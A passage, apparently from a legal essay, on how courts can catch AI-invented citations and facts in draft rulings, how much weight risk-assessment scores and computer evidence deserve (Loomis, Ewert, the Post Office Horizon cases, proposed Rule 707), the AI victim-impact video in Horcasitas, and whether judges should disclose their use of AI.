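Citators in legal databases help readers check whether a case is still good law. They list the later decisions that mention the case and flag those that reversed or overruled it. A flag applies to the whole case, even if the later court rejected only one part of it. In *Shahid*, Watkins relied on a 1991 decision about lawyers' fees that Georgia's highest court had overruled "on other grounds", meaning on a different question, so deleting every flagged case would have removed a sound authority.

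Some citation-checking tools now use AI. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, notes that the vendor of his chambers' citation tool has added AI to it, and he has his clerks verify its work. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, recommends a final review by a chatbot, then a citation tool, then a person. One of his suggested prompts asks the chatbot to be especially careful with authorities that seem "too on-point". This is good advice because invented cases tend to support exactly the point the drafter needs, and the quotation from *Booth*, for example, would have been nearly decisive on its own.

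Schlegel also suggests asking the chatbot to verify that quotations match their sources. A chatbot without access to the cited opinions cannot do this, and may still report that the quotations match. The human check later in his procedure should catch such mistakes, though he does not report how many errors the procedure finds.

### The record and the arguments

The simplest way to catch invented facts is to put a page reference to the filings, exhibits or transcript beside every factual sentence in the working draft, even if the judge later removes some of the references. A sentence that nobody can supply a reference for should come out.

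Neals issued an opinion on 30 June 2025 that would have failed this test. Shareholders had sued the drug company CorMedix for misleading investors, and the company asked him to dismiss the case. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the federal courts, later summarised the errors that the company's lawyers reported. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that the shareholders had never accused them of making. One was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". That is a serious mistake in a case about what the company told investors, and even a perfect check of the legal citations would not have found it.

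The opinion also quoted words that did not appear in the cited decisions and reported that courts had refused to dismiss other lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed.

A reader can check the draft's reasons by listing each side's arguments and marking where the draft answers them. The list should come from the briefs because the draft may omit arguments. This check matters most for proposed orders, whose drafters have little incentive to present the losing side's best argument. It is also the step most likely to reveal a binding precedent missing from the draft, like the one in *Henry County*, if the losing side cited it.

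AI can help check a draft ruling at little risk. Schlegel has a chatbot check whether the draft addresses every error that the appealing party alleged, and list the facts that one side emphasises and the other ignores. When the chatbot identifies something specific, the judge can verify it in the relevant paragraph, but she should be warier when it reports that nothing is missing.

### A second reader and the right file

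The second reader should start from the sources, not from the first reader's notes. If each reader independently misses 10% of errors, together they will miss 1%. In practice their misses won't be independent, since they may use the same database and trust the same software, and each may relax because the other is checking. The combined rate will therefore be between 1% and 10%. Wingate (2025), the Mississippi judge whose clerk had used AI on the restraining order, now has a second clerk review each draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases.

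These checks don't help if the court files a draft that skipped them. According to Neals, this happened with the CorMedix opinion. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals's chambers prohibited this, but he had communicated the policy only verbally. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including citation tools, but someone docketed an early draft before any of that review.

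Wingate's account is plausible, but he is the person responsible, and he does not explain who filed the draft or how the mix-up occurred. He also calls the experience "unforeseeable", which seems too generous. Nobody could have predicted what this intern would do, but filing the wrong version is an ordinary office accident, and Wingate gives the same explanation for an order he issued three weeks later. By then, lawyers had also been getting into trouble for two years over false material generated by ChatGPT.

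The errors stayed on the public docket for about three weeks. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of AI errors in court cases, told The Washington Times (2025) that lawyers discovered them when they tried to cite the opinion in a different lawsuit. The company's lawyers wrote to Neals on 22 July but did not ask him to reconsider the result, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. He withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one in August that reached the same result. Neals has since put his ban on AI drafting in writing and tightened the review of opinions.

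To avoid filing the wrong draft, chambers need one approved file, a record of who approved it, and a comparison between that file and the document that reaches the docket. A written ban alone would not prevent the mistake. Ordinary word processors can compare two files in seconds, and the comparison also exposes late changes that nobody reviewed. In Wilner's case, one law firm described the second version of its brief as a cosmetic correction to some screenshots, but that version also had new garbled typing near the end of the fake quotation.

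### What a spot check misses

A busy judge may prefer to check a few citations at random. Suppose an order has 40 citations, five of them false, and she checks five. The chance that the first one she picks is genuine is 35 out of 40. If it is, 34 of the remaining 39 are genuine, and so on. The chance that she picks only genuine ones is

(35/40) × (34/39) × (33/38) × (32/37) × (31/36) ≈ 0.49

She therefore has about a 49% chance of finding none of the false citations, even though one in eight is false. If the order had only one false citation, her chance of missing it would be 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. The table shows how slowly the odds improve as she checks more citations.

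| Citations checked out of 40 | Chance of missing all five false ones | Chance of missing a single false one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 75% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.04% | 25% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that she recognises a false citation whenever she looks it up. They also give only the chance of finding at least one. If she checks five citations in the order with five false ones, she will find 0.6 of the false ones on average, so if a spot check finds a false citation, she has to check all the others.

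Spot checks work reasonably well on documents with many bad citations. In the brief that misled Wilner, nine of the 27 citations were bad, and a random check of five would miss all nine only about 11% of the time. Spot checks work badly when an otherwise sound draft contains one invented case. Such drafts might become more common as the tools improve, and a clean spot check would then reassure judges more than it should.

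A judge can do better than chance by checking the cases on which the result depends, which protects the parties fairly well. But any false citations in the rest of the ruling remain, and other lawyers may rely on them, as they tried to do with the CorMedix opinion.

### The hours a full check takes

Nobody seems to have measured how long a full check takes, but it can be roughly estimated. If a reader needs two minutes to find a case and look at its later history, and another ten to read the relevant pages and compare any quotation, checking 40 citations takes eight hours. A second reader who repeats everything adds another eight. Checking the facts and arguments takes more time, depending on the size of the record.

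On these figures, fully checking five random citations takes an hour. Confirming that all 40 cases exist takes 80 minutes, or much less with software, and would find every invented case if the database is complete. So there is no good reason to check only a sample of the cases for existence. Reading the cases takes the most time, and is also the part of the check that software does least reliably.

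Sixteen hours is a long time to spend checking one order, and most orders will contain nothing false. If one draft in 50 had a false citation, a single reader would spend 400 hours for each bad draft caught, which would cost $20,000 at $50 an hour for a clerk's time. The true rate is unknown, and if it is much lower, the check would look like poor value.

However, missing an error also takes money and time to put right. Wilner put his own fees for dealing with one defective brief at about $26,100, even though he caught the problem before ruling. In *Payne*, nearly eight months passed between the faulty order and the decision cancelling it, and the trial court then had to rule again on whether a woman serving a life sentence should have a new trial.

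Courts can shift some of the work to the lawyer who drafts the order, for example by requiring a link to each case and a note of the passage that supports the point. This could save several of the ten minutes of reading. But the court should still open each case in its own database, because in *Mata v. Avianca* the lawyers filed copies of the opinions they had cited, and ChatGPT had made up the copies too.

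The easiest way to save time is to cite fewer cases. Charlotin points out that some judges and lawyers fill their writing with lists of citations copied from earlier opinions. If each citation takes twelve minutes to check, cutting an order from 40 citations to 15 reduces the first reader's work from eight hours to three. Many routine orders need only four or five, which one person can check in an hour. A judge who doesn't have time to check a citation can usually delete it, but if the ruling depends on it, she needs to read the case anyway.

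## Screening risk scores and machine-made evidence

A judge has less freedom in dealing with a risk score in a pre-sentence report, or a computer record on which the prosecution's case depends, than with a doubtful citation. She also can't check the score or record against an original in a legal database. She has to decide how much weight the tool deserves, but the vendor or the party offering the output usually holds most of the information she needs.

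### Loomis and the written warning

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in La Crosse, Wisconsin, to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor relied on them anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

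Loomis argued on appeal that his sentencing violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not test whether his score was accurate because the developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that COMPAS describes groups instead of individuals and considers gender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence, holding that judges may consider COMPAS scores "if used properly" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw).

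Under the ruling, a judge may use the scores to divert a low-risk offender from prison, to help decide whether probation officers could supervise someone safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. She may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and even in decisions about community supervision, they may not be the determining factor. She must also give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. Loomis's judge had given such reasons, and he later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

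A judge probably cannot keep these uses apart. An offender whom nobody can supervise safely in the community will normally go to prison, so a score that helps decide whether supervision is safe also helps decide whether to imprison. Loomis's own sentencing is an example. The requirement of independent reasons is easier to enforce because a higher court can read them, but a judge who has seen "high risk" may find the other reasons more convincing than she otherwise would.

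The court also required a written warning on every pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning tells the judge that the developer keeps the weighting of factors secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular individuals, and that nobody had yet checked the tool against a Wisconsin population. It adds that some researchers had asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that Northpointe built the tool to help prison and probation staff after sentencing, not to help judges choose sentences. The court expected officials to update the warning as research developed.

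Such a warning is easy to add, and some judges would not otherwise know that COMPAS was designed for a different purpose. But it does not let a judge test the formula. If the tool gives a defendant 8 out of 10, the judge cannot tell from the warning whether a Wisconsin validation would have made that a 7 or a 4, and so has no basis for choosing how much to discount the score. The warning is also identical on every report, and a judge who reads it several times a week will probably stop noticing it.

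The court answered the secrecy problem by saying that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers and were listed in his report. He could correct, for example, a report that gave him four earlier arrests instead of two, but he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score or argue that the tool gives arrests too much weight.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges not only to read a warning but also to set out on the record "a meaningful process of reasoning" about the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She also complained that the justices did not understand COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. A trial judge with a few minutes for each defendant is unlikely to do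 better, so Abrahamson's requirement seems workable only if somebody gives judges the facts in advance.

### Indiana and Canada

Indiana's highest court was more receptive to risk scores in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), six years before *Loomis*. Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property, and the trial judge mentioned his high score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire that a probation officer fills in from an interview and official records. The court held that a judge may not treat such a score as an aggravating factor or use it to set the length of a sentence, but may use it to decide how the offender serves the sentence. It upheld Malenchik's sentence because the trial judge had relied on other grounds, and it encouraged judges to consider scores from tools that research had shown to be valid.

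The distinction between the length of a sentence and how someone serves it is clearer than the one in *Loomis*, but it also has a gap, because the Indiana court allowed judges to use scores when deciding whether to suspend part of a sentence. Malenchik received six years with two suspended. If a lower score had led the judge to suspend four, he would have faced two years in prison instead of four, with the same six-year sentence.

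Malenchik argued that the LSI-R was unreliable, but he produced little evidence, and the court accepted the published research supporting the tool. Loomis lost partly because he could not prove harm from a formula he was not allowed to see. Both courts in effect left it to the defendant to show that the tool was faulty.

The Supreme Court of Canada placed the responsibility for checking risk tools on the prison service in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to estimate psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual offending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that the service had broken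 this duty because it had known for years of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but kept using them without checking whether they did.

The court did not find that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners. Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had not shown that the tools overstated his risk. The service had to research whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, and might have to stop using a tool if the results were bad.

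*Ewert* interpreted a statute about prison administration, so it does not bind sentencing judges, even in Canada. Its reasoning still seems better suited to sentencing than the American approach. A prison service or court administration has thousands of records and can commission a study, while a defendant has one case and usually a publicly funded lawyer. If defendants must prove that a tool fails for people like them, courts will reject every challenge to a tool that nobody has studied.

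### What to ask about a score

Preferably before a tool reaches the courtroom, a judge can ask whoever supplies its scores which population researchers validated it on, what outcome it predicts, how often it is wrong, and what the defence may inspect.

A national sample is weak evidence that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicted risk well in Dane County, because reoffending and policing differ from place to place. A large sample can also contain very few people like the defendant. Suppose the defendant is an Indigenous woman, and a validation study covers 10,000 people, including 150 Indigenous women, 30 of whom reoffend. The estimated rate for that group is 20%, but with so few people the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 14% to 26%, even though the estimate for the whole sample would be precise.

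"Recidivism" can mean several outcomes. A tool that predicts any new arrest within two years treats shoplifting and stabbing alike, so a judge worried about violence will learn less from it than the label suggests. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so two people who behave identically can have different chances of arrest, and a tool trained on arrest records will score them differently.

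Error rates need the most care, because a tool can seem accurate even when most of its warnings are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of them and 30% of the other 800. It flags 120 people who will reoffend and 240 who will not, so only 120 of its 360 warnings, or one in three, are correct.

A flag is still somewhat informative, since it raises the estimated risk of reoffending from 20% to 33%. Among the 640 people without a flag, 80 reoffend, or 12.5%. But a judge who detained everyone with a flag would detain two people who would not have reoffended for each one who would have, and "high risk" is a poor description of someone who probably will not reoffend.

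Overall accuracy can mislead in the other direction. This tool classifies 680 of the 1,000 defendants correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 68% accuracy, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 800 correctly.

In general, if *p* is the share of defendants who reoffend, *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *w* the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags,

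share of flagged people who reoffend = s × p ÷ (s × p + w × (1 − p))

The table keeps the same tool and changes only how common reoffending is.

| Share of defendants who reoffend | People flagged per 1,000 | Of those, reoffend | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 315 | 30 | 10% |
| 10% | 330 | 60 | 18% |
| 20% | 360 | 120 | 33% |
| 40% | 420 | 240 | 57% |

A risk tool's flag is much weaker evidence when the event it predicts is rare. Serious violence is rarer than reoffending in general, so a flag for violence needs a lower rate of false alarms to deserve the same weight. A judge should ask what proportion of flagged people in her own court went on to do what the tool predicted.

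The judge should also ask for the tool's error rates by group, though different measures of fairness may unavoidably conflict. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 20% of one group and 40% of another reoffend, that the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each, and that half of the people it flags in each go on to reoffend. For every 1,000 people in each group, the tool wrongly flags 120 of the 800 non-reoffenders in the first, or 15%, and 240 of the 600 in the second, or 40%. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool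 whose flags are equally reliable for both groups cannot also wrongly flag non-reoffenders and miss reoffenders at equal rates across the groups.

Validation cannot settle which kind of equality matters more. A judge deciding on detention has good reason to worry most about false alarms, because they put people in jail who would have done no harm. But if she discounts one group's scores to equalise false alarm rates, a flag will indicate different levels of risk for different groups, and she may be treating people differently by race, which is legally risky in the United States. At a minimum, she should know which kind of equality the vendor means when it calls the tool unbiased.

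Defence lawyers should at least see the inputs and the validation study. Access to the formula is more contested, but courts can grant it without destroying a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case, a New Jersey appeals court let the defence examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, under a confidentiality order. Defendants have less leverage at sentencing than they did in that case, where the prosecution had to prove that the method was reliable in order to use the results at trial.

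Even if the formula is secret, a judge can ask a probation officer to rerun the tool with one disputed fact changed. If removing a juvenile arrest drops the score from 8 to 5, the parties know how much that arrest affects the score. For accuracy alone, a secret formula with a good local study is better than a published one that nobody has tested. But the defendant also has a right to answer what the court relies on, which is a reason to prefer tools with public formulas, such as the PSA. If nobody can answer the questions about validation and error rates, the judge should decide without the score.

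### The presumption that a computer works

The Post Office prosecutions in the United Kingdom show what can happen when courts do not ask such questions about computer evidence. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Over about 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

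Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission criticised this requirement as burdensome and not very effective, because the person certifying the computer often knew little about it. After Parliament repealed the requirement, courts applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

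In theory this changed little. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, and it also had to prove that the computer was reliable if the defendant produced some evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that contained evidence of faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for such records before her trial in 2010. She did not get what she needed, and the court refused to stop the case. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

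In a 2019 civil case, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In *Hamilton v. Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon, had failed to investigate or disclose them, and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. The judges called these prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. They upheld the other three convictions because those cases did not depend on Horizon's reliability.

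The *Hamilton* judgment rested more on the Post Office's conduct than on the presumption, so it is unclear whether a different rule would have prevented the convictions. It might not have prevented Misra's, because a Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system at her trial. But a prosecutor who had to prove reliability in every case would have had to produce evidence of Horizon's faults or swear that there were none, and many defendants pleaded guilty before their cases reached that stage.

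The presumption is also statistically weaker than it looks. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time, yet it produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 28, one in three shortfalls is false. Prosecutors bring only the shortfalls to court, so a judge who reasons that the computer is nearly always right will underestimate the chance that the shortfall in a given case is false.

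Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024 but did not change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform from January to April 2025, and tried to separate complicated software from simpler material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The presumption was still in force in mid-2025. Judges could order more disclosure without waiting for Parliament. For a system like Horizon, that means the log of known errors, complaints from other users, and a record of who could change the data and when they did.

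### Proposed Rule 707

American courts can admit a machine's output on fairly thin proof, though they do not have quite the same presumption. In federal trials, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be helpful, based on sufficient facts, and produced by reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A party who offers software output without an expert can sometimes avoid these requirements. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains that such a party usually has to show only that the output is relevant and is what the party claims it is.

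Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same evidence, the output would have to meet Rule 702's tests. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Before the patient's lawyer could show the report to the jury, the judge would want to know what data the system was trained on, how often it misses a disease or reports one that isn't there, and whether the developer had tested it on patients like this one.

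Some state judges already ask such questions under existing rules. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington state, the judge excluded a mobile-phone video that the defence had sharpened with AI, because the software added detail that the camera had not recorded and forensic video analysts had not accepted the method. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert said he had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not recall what he had asked it. The judge typed a similar question into Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. The spread of about 0.3% matters little for the damages, but it showed that the expert's check was not repeatable. The judge held that parties must disclose AI-generated evidence so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

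These rulings give some support to the American Bar Association, which opposes Rule 707 as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But in both cases an expert who could be questioned presented the AI material, while Rule 707 addresses AI evidence offered without such an expert.

Other critics disagree about whether the proposal covers too much or too little. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, fears that it could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. This worry is reasonable because the proposal does not define "machine-generated". Some commentators think the rule is too narrow because it applies only when a party acknowledges that a machine produced the evidence. Another objection is cost. A litigant with little money may be unable to hire someone to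 explain a complex system, although the rule is meant for evidence that comes without an expert.

Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) also includes the complaint that judges would have to translate a vocabulary written for human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". This complaint seems the least serious of the objections. Sufficient facts translate to suitable training and input data, and reliable methods to measured error rates. Although a judge cannot cross-examine software about its reasoning, she can ask how often it was wrong on cases with known answers, which courts have seldom been able to ask of human experts.

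Rule 707's effect on a system like Horizon is less clear. An employee can read out an account balance without being an expert, so a judge might well decide that the rule does not apply to ordinary accounting software. If so, the rule would not cover the kind of program that produced the largest known set of wrongful convictions from computer evidence. A broader rule would face the objection about surveillance footage.

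The proposal has stalled. The advisory committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and received more than 70 written comments. On 7 May 2026 the committee chose not to advance it. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that members first wanted to digest a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and hold a symposium. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

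The committee has also held back a separate proposal, Rule 901(c), on suspected deepfakes. At present, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* explains that, under the new rule, if the opponent made an initial showing that AI had fabricated the recording, the party offering it would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely genuine than not. In the survey, 15 judges reported having met deepfake issues, a small number that leaves out any deepfakes nobody noticed. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge dismissed the case after noticing that a supposed witness video was a deepfake. It had a flat voice and repeating facial expressions, flaws that better fakes will not have.

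Neither proposal would cover the risk scores in *Loomis* or *Malenchik*, even if the federal rules governed state courts. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings, and most states have a similar exception. Judges at these hearings may consider nearly anything, so due process is the main limit.

### The avatar at a sentencing

Arizona's Court of Appeals applied that limit to AI-generated material on 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in 2021 during a confrontation at a traffic light, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Victims' families in Arizona may address the judge before sentencing. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that ten people spoke at the hearing in May 2025 and nearly 50 sent written statements. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales,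 then played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke words she had written, in a copy of his voice. The likeness said it was an AI recreation.

The avatar told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the sentencing judge, Todd Lang, as saying "I loved that AI" and reports that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. The defence had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine. Lang imposed ten and a half, the maximum available because the prosecution had alleged no aggravating factors.

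Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show the appeals court that there had been a fundamental error. His lawyer argued that the lifelike video carried undue emotional weight and that Horcasitas had no real chance to rebut it. The state replied that the video accurately portrayed Pelkey's character and matched something he had once written. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was openly the sister's work and no different from other videos that families show.

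The three judges upheld the conviction but cancelled the sentence. They objected that the avatar presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" as if they were Pelkey's own (quoted in CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). They did not object to the real footage of him that the family had included. Everyone in the courtroom knew that the video was artificial, but the video also presented the avatar as a true representation of Pelkey, and the judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

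Wisconsin's justices had trusted a written warning to keep judges from misusing a risk score, but Arizona's judges did not think a label could make up for what the avatar did. The difference in the material may justify the different treatment. Even a poor risk score can be evidence of risk, and a warning can help a judge discount it, whereas an invented speech is no evidence of what a dead man would have said, beyond what his sister could have told the court herself. Lang's comments suggest that the label did not work on him, since he knew software had made the video and still called the forgiveness genuine.

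The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025) argued the opposite shortly after the hearing. It argued that relatives already speak on behalf of the dead, that courts already allow photographs and videos of a victim's life, and that by sentencing there is no risk of biasing a decision about guilt. The last point is right, but it does not rule out bias about the length of a prison term, and the war-crimes experiment suggests that sympathy can sway judges too. The comparison with photographs is also imperfect, because a photograph records a moment that happened.

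The decision is weaker on how the video affected the sentence. The avatar spoke of forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum, so on its face the video should have helped Horcasitas. It could have hurt him by making Pelkey seem more admirable and his death a greater loss, but ten live speakers were trying to do the same, and nobody can separate their influence from the avatar's. The appeals judges admitted that the record did not show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, and relied on Lang's comments to conclude that it had played a role. A judge who had watched the same video and said nothing about it would have been much harder to reverse. This gives judges a reason to stay silent, yet Abrahamson's remedy for risk scores depends on judges saying how machine-made material affected them.

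The ruling still lets families say the same things themselves, and Wales has said she is prepared to read the avatar's words at the new hearing. She may have to wait, because KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reported on 30 October that prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court.

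## Finding out that AI was used and objecting in time

Gabriel Horcasitas knew that the avatar at his sentencing was artificial, but someone who loses a case in a written ruling usually knows much less about whether AI was used. Judges and clerks draft in private, few courts require them to say what software they used, and the parties see only the finished text.

Asking the judge may not reveal that AI was used. In July 2025 Mississippi's lawyers pointed out errors in Judge Wingate's restraining order. He replaced the order but declined to explain the errors at the time, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. He gave his account of a clerk's use of AI in a letter dated 21 October, after a senator had written to him.

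### What gives AI away

A citation that leads to the wrong case or to nothing is the easiest sign of AI use to check. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's lawyer cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, supposedly a 2005 decision in the fifth series of California's appellate reports, but the reports were still in their fourth series that year. A real 2004 case has that name, but it is about changing a custody order.

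A person working from memory can get a year or a volume wrong, so a wrong number alone is weak evidence of AI use. The error is more suspicious if the real case also has nothing to do with the point, but even then the person who cited it may not have used AI. The fictitious *Twigg* case in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, the dispute over the dog, came from a blogger's article on Reddit, which a friend had sent to Munoz. The opinion, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reproduces, does not identify the blogger's source. Munoz's lawyer later supplied two more citations and a date for *Twigg*, all false, and conceded that AI might have produced them.

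Another sign of AI use is a fact that appears nowhere in the record. Wingate's first order mentioned eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, according to PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a partisan commentary that quotes the appeals court's opinion. Stray names can also get in when a clerk reuses an old order as a template, which is the likelier explanation if the names appear in another of the judge's cases.

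Leftover chatbot text, such as an offer to make the draft more formal, is nearly conclusive evidence that someone used a chatbot. It does not show who did, since the text may have come from a party's proposed order, or whether the chatbot did more than correct the grammar. Unfilled placeholders are weaker evidence because ordinary templates contain them too.

Mistakes that appear in both a ruling and a party's brief suggest that the judge copied from the brief. The judge in *H. C.* reproduced a passage from the father's brief that included *Enrique M.* and a missing space after a section symbol, and the appeals judges inferred that she might have copied and pasted it. In the two texts as they quote them, the ruling leaves out the word "objectively" from the last sentence, so somebody seems to have read the passage closely enough to edit it.

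A party does not need to prove that AI was involved to challenge a ruling that cites fake cases. Citing a nonexistent case is a legal error whoever invented it, and Judge Watkins vacated the Georgia divorce order without deciding where its fake cases came from. A list of cases that nobody can find is also harder for the judge to deny than an accusation of using AI.

### Should judges have to say?

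James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The invisible co-judge* (2025) that judges should disclose the questions they asked an AI system and the answers they received. He asks how litigants can persuade a judge, or a higher court review her decision, if a system that cannot explain its outputs has influenced her reasoning. He also thinks public trust depends on a process people can understand. Disclosure would not show how the model works, but it would let a party correct a false answer, which is what fairness mainly requires.

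Opponents of disclosure reply that judges have never had to say which paragraphs a law clerk drafted, and that judges need to be able to try out bad ideas in private. They also fear that losing parties would appeal merely because a ruling mentioned AI.

The comparison with clerks works well for proofreading and for summaries of the parties' own documents, but poorly when a chatbot supplies a fact or an authority from outside the case, because the parties then have something new to answer. Disclosing AI use is not itself a ground for overturning a ruling, and higher courts could quickly reject needless appeals based on it. Some litigants would still appeal, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

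Courts have reached different answers, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's survey of guidelines shows.

| Court or body | Position on disclosure by judges |
|---|---|
| Colombia | Judges and staff must say whether they used AI in a decision, how, and which tools |
| South Korea, research society on AI in the courts, 2025 | Judges must give sufficient information about AI use that significantly affects a criminal defendant's right to a defence |
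| UNESCO, draft guidelines | The judiciary should proactively publish key information about its AI systems |
| New York City Bar Association | The state judiciary should consider disclosing AI use in decisions |
| California, 2025 | Policies of courts that allow generative AI must include disclosure requirements |
| England and Wales | Judges need not describe their research or preparatory work |
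| New Zealand | Judges need not disclose; staff should discuss their use with the judge |

California's rule, including its disclosure requirement, does not cover judges' decisions in cases. Mixon reports that the model policy drafted in early 2025 called for disclosure when AI output contributed substantially to a public document.

Some judges disclose their use of AI voluntarily. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal had to decide whether the British tax authority should search for and hand over more documents in eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. He granted part of the request, then explained that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents and had not used it for legal research. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate.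 He named Microsoft's Copilot Chat as the private tool that the judiciary provides. He thought the case was suitable for AI because both sides had argued entirely in writing and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

The parties can compare McNall's account of their arguments with what they wrote, so they are well placed to notice a bad summary. But he did not publish the summaries or his prompts. If the decision overlooks an argument, nobody outside his chambers can tell whether the software or McNall left it out.

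Voluntary disclosure is also weak because the judges who volunteer are probably the careful ones. Wingate and Neals, whose staff had put false material into rulings, described the AI use publicly only after the Senate inquiry. A duty to disclose would have to require judges to ask their staff about AI use, since Neals's intern had told nobody. A narrower duty than Colombia's might be enough, under which judges would disclose AI use that supplied reasons or facts and show the parties any outside information before ruling.

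### A record that a higher court could use

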